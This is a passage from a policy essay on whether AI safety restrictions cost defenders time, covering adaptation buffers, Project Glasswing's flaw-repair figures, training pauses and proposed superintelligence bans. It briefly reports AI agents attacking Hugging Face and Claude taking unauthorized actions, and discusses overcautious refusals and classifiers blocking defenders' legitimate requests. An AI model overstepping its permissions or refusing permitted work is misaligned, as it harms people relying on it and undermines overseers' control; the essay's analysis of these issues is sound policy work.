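The objection's fifth premise, that nothing makes up for what defenders lose, would be false if restrictions gave defenders enough extra time and they used it well. Developing vaccines, repairing software and stockpiling masks take time, no matter who has the best AI model. But a restriction can provide that time only while the capability is still scarce, and people may waste the time they gain.

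### Toner's case for adaptation buffers

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts most of the case for restrictions. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some people would try, and that one attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she disagrees that the only remedy is to deny most people access to dangerous models indefinitely.

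Her reason is that the cost of any given capability falls quickly. The best model costs more to train each year, but once one developer has reached a certain level, others can match it for much less. Toner therefore separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target deals with whichever systems are most advanced, and these need enormous computing clusters that a government can find and count. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target, which means trying to control one ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Every year, more people can afford a model with that ability.

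She compares this to a world in which building a bomb took less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner thinks the danger remains even if the controls are hopeless, so she proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available, to build defences. Preparation can start even before the capability exists if people can forecast clearly enough that it is coming, so better forecasting lengthens the buffer. Restrictions then have the more modest purpose of lengthening it further by keeping the newest models private for some months or years.

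Much of what she would do with the time doesn't need AI. She suggests helping power and water companies rework their security, planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She would also encourage defenders to build new tools with the best models before attackers have equivalent ones.

The plan could fail if someone found a technique that suddenly made already publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer, or if infrastructure companies turned out to be very slow to change. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

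### Nonproliferation or resilience

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued for lasting denial in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Their nonproliferation plan would track advanced chips to keep them from the wrong people, guard the weights of dangerous models against theft, and add safeguards to the models that people can use. Toner doesn't object to any of these measures, only to the idea that they could keep a capability scarce permanently.

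Their approach makes most sense where defences may never catch up. If scientists can't find a vaccine against an engineered virus, no buffer will be long enough. The uranium comparison suggests that denying access gets harder every year, but it may still be worthwhile for the first few years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation could leave society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to supply capable models, a single jailbreak or security failure at one of them affects everyone who relies on it. They prefer resilience, which includes early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers who look for problems, and encouraging defenders to adopt AI. They would put many defences outside the model, because an email filter can detect that a message is part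 of a fraud when the model that wrote it could not.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. If so, there is plenty of time to build resilience. But defenders such as hospitals and software maintainers are slow to change too, while criminal gangs can adopt new tools without going through formal procurement. Slow adoption may therefore be less reassuring for defence than for the economy in general.

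The practical disagreement may be smaller than it looks. When Toner questions people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds they want something temporary, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. She suspects that some mainly fear losing control of AI but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. They then seem to outsiders to be demanding permanent and invasive controls.

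### How far open-weight models trail

The buffer has probably become shorter than Toner assumed. She wrote in 2025 that a capability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip. That August, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming card could match the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

Estimates of how far open-weight models in general lag behind the best closed models have also fallen. Epoch put the lag at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in October 2025. It used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have closed quite as fast as they suggest. Saxe's July 2026 estimate of a few months is close to Epoch's later one.

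These are averages over general tests, and the lag in dangerous capabilities could be longer or shorter. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests, so an open-weight model may be further behind in real use than on those tests. But an attacker may not need the best model. In Anthropic's tests after the June export order, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

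Three months is enough time to repair a flaw in a popular web browser, but hardly enough for a water company to replace its control systems. Even Moderna's exceptionally quick vaccine took eleven months. A restriction that added another three months would double the buffer to six, but most of the slow work would still be unfinished. Defenders can finish that work in time only if they act on a forecast, as Toner recommends, rather than waiting for the model to appear.

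### Speeding up protection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, which he called differential technological development. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against dangers from nature or from other technologies. The order can matter even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because a vaccine may prevent more harm if it arrives before the weapon it protects against.

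In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues turned this into advice for governments and research funders. They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies, which protect people against it, and substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. A better classifier would be a safety technology, and a respirator would be a defensive one. A substitute might be a narrow program that checks software for flaws but can't write working exploits.

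The principle is harder to apply to a dual-use model, because the dangerous technology is also the defensive one. If a developer removed Mythos's hacking ability before releasing it, the model could no longer test software as a hacker would. But the developer can choose who gets the model first, so that defensive uses come before harmful ones.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to favour inventions that make the world easier to defend without giving anyone too much power. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, more secure software and better ways of checking what is true online.

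In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposed first making people who build and use AI legally liable for harm. As a fallback, if liability seemed too weak as danger approached, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly approval from several international bodies. The same approval would work for every chip, so no country could keep its own running while switching off everyone else's. He thought a year of serious preparation could achieve far more than many years of complacency.

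Buterin therefore supports both faster defences and a severe restriction, which shows that people don't have to choose between them. The two could still conflict in practice. If the cut applied only to industrial chips, defenders would be unable to scan code in large data centres, while attackers could still run existing open-weight models on their own machines. The cut would help most with countermeasures that need little computing, such as air filters and manual repairs, and against capabilities that no model yet had.

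### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes close to a real test of Toner's proposal. In April 2026, it gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. According to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, the project began with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

Mosk's study suggests that these partners used the time fairly well, since they disclosed more flaws without taking longer to repair them. But the partners were mostly large companies working on their own products. Anthropic has also scanned open-source software, which companies worldwide use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs to this software have been much slower.

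Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, analysed the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks flaws in open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives his counts as of 2 November:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Entered in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
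| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, while the number of candidates had risen by nearly 12,000. At that rate, maintainers would need about 50 years to deal with the outstanding reports.

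The ledger probably misses many repairs, though. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares Garrity's analysis with Anthropic's own dashboard, which listed 629 flaws with a published fix, including the 217 in the ledger. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can also repair their own products without any entry in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has some interest in a dramatic comparison, but even on Anthropic's figures, only about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws it had by then reported to 680 projects had a published fix.

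### The repair bottleneck

Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company said its capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. It now offers free scans to projects that ask for them. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these projects receive the results without human review. Maintainers therefore get warnings sooner, but they have to check the findings themselves as well as make the repairs.

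The experience of cURL, the data-transfer tool whose maintainer had earlier taken a break from such reports, shows how much checking that can involve. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, cURL rejected 19 and rated six as minor flaws, and nine were still undecided. Anthropic says that 94.2 per cent of its findings are real, but KIberblick says this covers only the 6,376 that outside firms had checked. The percentage also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't want to fix.

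Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them may help. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning project that verifies each flaw and prepares reproducible evidence before contacting anyone. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. KIberblick has a stake in this comparison and its sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because maintainers can act on a verified report straight away.

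AI can't yet replace skilled people in repairing software flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with relaxed safeguards to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few repairs met this standard. The models often blocked only some ways of exploiting a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers chose difficult flaws and didn't test Mythos, so newer models may do better on ordinary flaws.

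An organisation that controls its own code and can pay people to work on it can make repairs much faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes such an effort within Anthropic. Volunteers need more help to do the same. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Split equally among the 680 projects, the fund would give each about $51,000, enough to pay for part of one engineer's time for a year.

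The time available for repairs is getting shorter. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, says the reason is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Garrity's figures fit this, as the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in about two months. If other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers may be finding them too.

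Attackers had so far exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the restriction on Mythos was working, or that attackers already had enough old flaws, as Saxe believes. It also leaves out the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't published.

Defenders therefore used the head start mostly to find flaws, and much less to repair those in open-source software. The restriction was still useful, because releasing Mythos to everyone in April would have left the same flaws unrepaired with more people able to find them. But another three months would probably only have lengthened the list of findings unless someone also paid for more maintainers.

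### Who a head start leaves out

A hospital without access to Mythos can still benefit from Project Glasswing by installing the updates that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco produce. Defenders gain least if they run old equipment, custom software, or products from a small supplier that isn't a partner. They can even end up worse off, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and then target organisations that take months to install the fix.

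Anthropic has gradually widened access. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product for security teams, and planned to put it into other companies' defensive tools. In October it brought in 11 firms that protect industrial systems. It also combined Project Glasswing with its verification programme to create three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

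Access may have come too late to give some defenders a head start. The original partners received Mythos Preview in early April, and Mythos 5 reached Claude Security four and a half months later. If open-weight models trail by about three months, attackers could have had something comparable before defenders who relied on Claude Security did. If the lag in hacking ability is a year, those defenders still had a head start of over seven months. A developer needs to know how long the lag is before deciding how slowly to widen access.

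Exclusion can also affect people who only assess the danger. The British government's AI Security Institute reportedly didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute evaluates models and doesn't repair software, so this didn't delay any patches. But a government that can't test a model early is less able to warn its hospitals and power companies about what attackers will soon be able to do.

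### Slowing the whole frontier

Glasswing delayed attackers' access to an existing model. Some people also want to slow the development of new models. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They thought society might need time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

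In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive also supported slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). He said that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time, and models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

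Alignment is mainly a defence against AI systems that act on their own. A perfectly obedient model could still help a criminal who got past its safeguards. The time Amodei wants would therefore help defend against misuse only if someone also spent it on patches, vaccines or better classifiers.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Protecting the weights better helps against misuse, because a thief could run the model without any classifier. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. *Anthropic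 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this passage.

The training delay doesn't take any current model away from defenders (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The public can still use Fable 5.2, and vetted professionals can still apply for Mythos 5.2. The effect of the release pause is less certain. Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted defenders while general release is paused, as it did in April, but CyberScoop, Axios and Fortune don't report whether it is doing so. Early access would give those defenders a head start, but without it they have to wait for the model just as attackers do.

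Restricting release and delaying training also affect the adaptation buffer differently. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a capability in January, and other developers would have made it widely available in June. If Anthropic finishes the model on time but gives it only to defenders, they have five months to use it. If Anthropic instead starts training six weeks late and the other developers aren't affected, defenders have only three and a half months. A training delay leaves the buffer unchanged only if the other developers are delayed by as much as Anthropic, perhaps because they train on its model's output. Any delay in wide availability beyond June gives defenders more time for slow work that doesn't need the new model, such as replacing old hospital equipment.

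Anthropic seems to be using the time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Starting in April, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing.

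### How much delay a pause produces

A training delay at one company may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can presumably start training in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

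Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay may lose Anthropic a large part of its lead over OpenAI while hardly changing when the world gets a dangerous model. The delay therefore does little for defenders unless it leads competitors to slow down as well.

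The forecasters expect more from a waiting period, during which a developer can't use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and Amodei wants a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress. These figures are very uncertain and concern AI's general abilities, so they don't show how much later a criminal would get a particular hacking tool.

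Of the measures for slowing the whole frontier, a waiting period hinders defensive work the least. The developer can't use the new model to speed up its own research, but the rule doesn't stop it from giving the model to a software company to find flaws. With a training delay, the model wouldn't exist yet.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how far to slow AI development. Amodei rejects stopping it as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's example will make other companies more careful, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, replies in *On Dario's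 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also encourages them to race by racing to stay ahead. If so, Anthropic's commercial success may have shortened the adaptation buffers that its limited releases are meant to lengthen.

### Whether faster growth could reduce risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a theoretical argument that slowing down can increase the total danger. In their economic model, new technology makes people richer but can also create risks of catastrophes that could destroy civilisation. The hazard rate is the chance of such a catastrophe in a given period. The model shows how the speed of progress affects the chance that one ever happens.

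Suppose a civilisation has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, during which the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year. If the stage lasts 20 years, the total risk is:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 20) = 18 per cent

If progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts ten years, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. Acceleration reduces the total risk because people spend less time in danger.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell add a second effect, through spending on safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption to stay safe. Under a good enough policy, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls as society spends more on protection. Faster growth may raise the hazard rate in the short run, but it makes people rich enough to pay for this protection sooner.

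The result assumes that governments respond to the danger by paying for safety, that this spending works well enough to offset the new risks, and that the danger comes mainly from remaining at a certain stage of technology, not from the changes themselves. Suppose instead that a civilisation has to take 20 steps, such as releasing 20 new models, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is then 18 per cent however fast it takes them. If hurrying leaves so little time to prepare that each step becomes twice as dangerous, the total rises to 33 per cent, and slowing down is safer.

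Misuse of AI has features of both cases. A known flaw in a water company's software is dangerous until it is repaired, so anything that speeds up the repair helps. But each new model gives attackers abilities that defenders haven't had time to prepare for. Faster AI progress would shorten the dangerous period only if repairs and vaccines also arrived faster, and Project Glasswing's results suggest that repairs to open-source software don't automatically keep up with the discovery of flaws.

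The model also concerns economic growth in general, whereas the restrictions in dispute apply to AI. A year's delay to frontier models wouldn't necessarily make a country too poor to buy respirators or pay software maintainers. If AI eventually adds a lot to economic growth, a long pause could sacrifice much more of that growth and delay some of the spending on safety. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner and Trammell's reasoning could therefore oppose a long pause and still support a short restriction on a dangerous AI model, provided that governments and companies pay for protection in the meantime.

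## Whether safety advocacy is the cause, and what else it brings about

The objection's fourth premise is that safety advocates helped cause the delays and refusals described so far, which count against the advocates only if this is true. One way to test the premise is to ask whether a similar restriction would have come at about the same time if nobody had campaigned for it.

### Who imposed the restrictions of 2026

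The grades in this table are rough judgements, based on who made each decision and what reasons they gave.

| Restriction | Who brought it about | Link to advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force from January) | State legislature, with advocacy groups as sponsors | Strong |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic | Moderate, indirect |
| Fable 5's first classifiers (June) | Anthropic | Moderate, indirect |
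| Export order (June) | Federal officials, after Amazon's warning | Weak |
| Fable 5's wider cyber classifier (late June) | Anthropic, under the export order | Weak |
| Anthropic's training delay and release pause (November) | Anthropic's chief executive | Fairly strong |
| Reported request to limit cryptography research (December) | National Security Agency | Weak |

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists it among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law and doesn't stop anyone from using a model. The export order did cut defenders off abruptly, but its link to advocacy is much weaker.

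The administration that issued the order generally disliked the advocates' ideas. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, putting him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such a government is unlikely to have issued the order to please campaigners.

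Advocates may still have influenced what officials feared. In his essay, Amodei counts Anthropic among the safety advocates, and the company had been warning since April that models like Mythos were dangerously good at hacking. Without those warnings, officials might have taken Amazon's call less seriously. But the warnings described a real ability of Anthropic's product, and the government would have needed to know about it even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety.

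In the same essay, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but he wanted officials to act on an independent assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. A law on those terms would probably have made it harder to issue an order like the one in June, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice. His request is therefore more consistent with his company's complaints about that order than it first looks.

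The reported request about cryptography has an even weaker link to safety advocacy. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their findings themselves, and the NSA was trying to influence cryptographic research decades before anyone campaigned about AI.

### How advocates influence developers

Critics have a better case on developers' own safeguards. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and the company's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on threats to human survival. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy requiring specified safeguards for any model that reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. It credited the group now called METR, which evaluates AI models, with some of the thinking behind the policy.

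Other developers followed. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, note that 16 companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish how they assess risk and not to publish models that exceeded thresholds they considered intolerable. Advocates thus helped to establish the idea that a bad test result should lead to a restriction. Years later, a classifier may block a defender's request because of that idea, even if no campaigner asked for that classifier.

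But developers would have some safeguards anyway. A company that sells a model to the public has legal and commercial reasons not to help criminals. Zelikow and colleagues point out that if a government institute found catastrophic risks that clearly outweighed a product's usefulness, the resulting liability could bankrupt even the largest companies.

Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders roughly indicates how much a company's culture might matter. Anthropic's model refused requests about three times as often as the model from Meta, a company with much weaker ties to the safety movement. If Meta's rate reflects ordinary commercial caution, such caution would account for about a third of Anthropic's refusals, and the advocates' influence might account for some of the rest. The comparison is weak, though, because the models probably received different questions, and the gap could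 come from differences in training unrelated to views on AI safety.

Self-interest also makes it hard to say what counts as advocacy. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios predicted that Amodei's proposals would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. A large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business. If either accusation is right, some of what critics blame on the safety movement is ordinary corporate strategy.

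The November measures are the clearest case of an advocate restricting his own company. Amodei may have delayed training for security reasons alone, but he announced the delay in an essay that also called for legislation.

### SB 53 and mandatory testing

Advocates' proposals differ greatly in how much they would limit defenders, and California's SB 53 hardly limits them at all. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, but the law doesn't let officials block a release.

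SB 53 has no special exemption for security or medical research, and hardly needs one. It excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model. This rule is sensible, and if Anthropic had applied it to Amazon's jailbreak in June, it would have had less reason to widen its classifier.

The law may have a side effect on defenders. A large developer must follow its published plan, so any safeguard in the plan becomes partly a legal duty. The developer can change the plan but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A manager who wants to loosen an overcautious classifier may therefore have to justify the decision publicly.

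Amodei's June proposals go much further. A qualified outside body would test every model above a certain level of computing power for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of these areas.

His proposals don't exempt defenders. Lawmakers could fairly easily add an exemption allowing a model that fails the cybersecurity test to be released to vetted security teams, as Mythos Preview was. Without one, officials might treat even a limited release as deployment and block it, and defenders would lose their head start. The proposed tests also measure only danger, so a model that refused to help any incident responder could pass them all.

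However, Amodei wants less regulation of medicines. He says a drug candidate typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and that AI could soon overwhelm the system with new candidates. He suggests that regulators set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and for using computer-generated control groups so that trials need fewer volunteers. He says these reforms may also help with biodefence.

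If the reforms worked, they would shorten the longest delays in D, the time needed to put a countermeasure in place. They could also let bad drugs through, as Amodei acknowledges. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety advocates favour precaution everywhere, because he would be stricter about the technology that creates the danger and more permissive about the remedies.

### Pauses and bans

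A pause affects defenders differently because it applies to models that don't exist yet. The best-known call for a pause is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Defenders could have kept using the models they had, so they needed no exemption.

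*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a far longer halt. It would postpone AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades, until people had developed and implemented proper safeguards. The main aim is to prevent human extinction, not misuse. Decades would be plenty of time to replace old hospital equipment or build vaccine factories, but any countermeasure that depended on a more capable model would have to wait.

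During a pause, attackers would keep their existing AI models too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model of software flaws, the worst time to pause is when each side can find about half of the flaws, because attackers then have the most flaws that defenders have missed. Nobody knows how close today's AI models are to that point. Campaigners for a pause could reasonably reply that accepting more zero-days is justified if it prevents extinction, but that is different from arguing that a pause helps defenders.

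The proposal that best fits the critics' description is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

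Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, an open-weight model from 2024, used nearly four times the pause's threshold. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the agency to build or sell the systems it had covered.

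Defenders would have more trouble with another part of the bill. It lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of the traits is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers, which the sponsors say today's models already have. Roll Call reports that another is the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

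Security teams use Mythos 5 because it can hack. If the bill passed in this form, they would probably lose it, and the ban on possession could also apply to a company that runs a capable open-weight model on its own machines, while criminals would keep using their copies. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its reading follows fairly naturally from the listed traits and the sponsors' own description of current models.

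The sponsors' summary mentions no exemption for security or medical research. It says the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", which might suggest that authorised testing is acceptable. But a model uses the same skills for both, so developers can't easily remove one capability and keep the other. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill could still restrict a model that helps design vaccines if the model also gave significant help to someone designing a biological weapon.

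Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by combining thresholds for computing power with exemptions and different levels of requirements, as LawAI advised in its comments on a draft report for California on frontier models. The Ban Act could, for example, let vetted defenders use models with hacking ability under supervision.

The bill has clear links to advocacy. Cappelletti reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Sanders's office had cited the 2023 pause letter in support of an earlier bill, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. British lawmakers have also proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

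Events also contributed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders' announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face. Other advocates had doubts about the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

So if the Ban Act became law, the first four premises of the objection could all be true of the same restriction. It has not, and no defender has lost a tool because of it. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI would be an important priority for the new Congress. The narrower ban would be less of a problem for defenders, unless lawmakers defined it so broadly that it covered any model good at programming.

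### Money and people

Andreessen's complaint about diverted effort doesn't depend on any restriction becoming law. Evidence for it would be a funder moving money from defence to campaigning, or a legislature dropping a defence programme to work on a ban.

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, says that governments and developers too often treat AI as a threat to contain and neglect its use in defence, such as detecting strange behaviour in a power grid or toxin genes in a DNA order. He wants the government to fund such tools and help small utilities and schools use them. But he doesn't measure how much restriction campaigns take from defence. He says AI companies' money goes mostly to making general-purpose models more capable, which suggests that safety advocates aren't the main competitor for that money.

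The best-documented funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long paid for both AI safety work and biological defence. Its published grants and investments include these:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $35.5 million (2017 and 2019) | Pandemic preparedness |
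| Sherlock Biosciences | $17.5 million (2019) | Quick diagnostic tests |
| Institute for Protein Design, University of Washington | About $11.4 million (from 2017) | A universal flu vaccine and protein-design software |
| RAND, a policy research institute | More than $15 million (2023) | Research on AI and biosecurity |
| Center for AI Safety | About $9.2 million (2022 and 2023) | AI safety |

This selection shows that the same funder can support both kinds of work, but not what Coefficient Giving would have spent on defence if it had never taken an interest in AI. The purely biological grants in the table are also older than the AI ones, so a critic might suspect that the funder's priorities shifted. However, Coefficient Giving has kept a separate biosecurity programme, and its interest in both fields comes from a concern about catastrophes that could kill very many people.

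Some organisations also do both. SecureBio, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, looks for unfamiliar pathogens by sequencing genetic material from sewage. It also tests how much AI models know about dangerous biology. Esvelt helped develop SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders. Such organisations may still have to choose between projects, but knowledge from one can help with another.

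The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) work is more mixed. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its researchers have worked on ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models, which is closer to a safeguard than to a defence outside the model. CAIS also published *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest article by Steve Newman, a co-founder of the company behind Google Docs. He wants to regulate access to dangerous models, but says this can't be the only line of defence. His suggestions include safer programming languages, easier updates, and a legal way for well-meaning people to scan the internet for vulnerable systems.

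Anthropic also spends money on both politics and defence. In early 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, and in August it announced its $35 million fund for open-source security. The $20 million could have paid for more open-source maintainers, but so could the more than $100 million that Leading the Future, a political group opposed to strict AI regulation, raised from Andreessen's firm and others. If political spending counts as a loss to defence, that applies to opponents of regulation as well as supporters.

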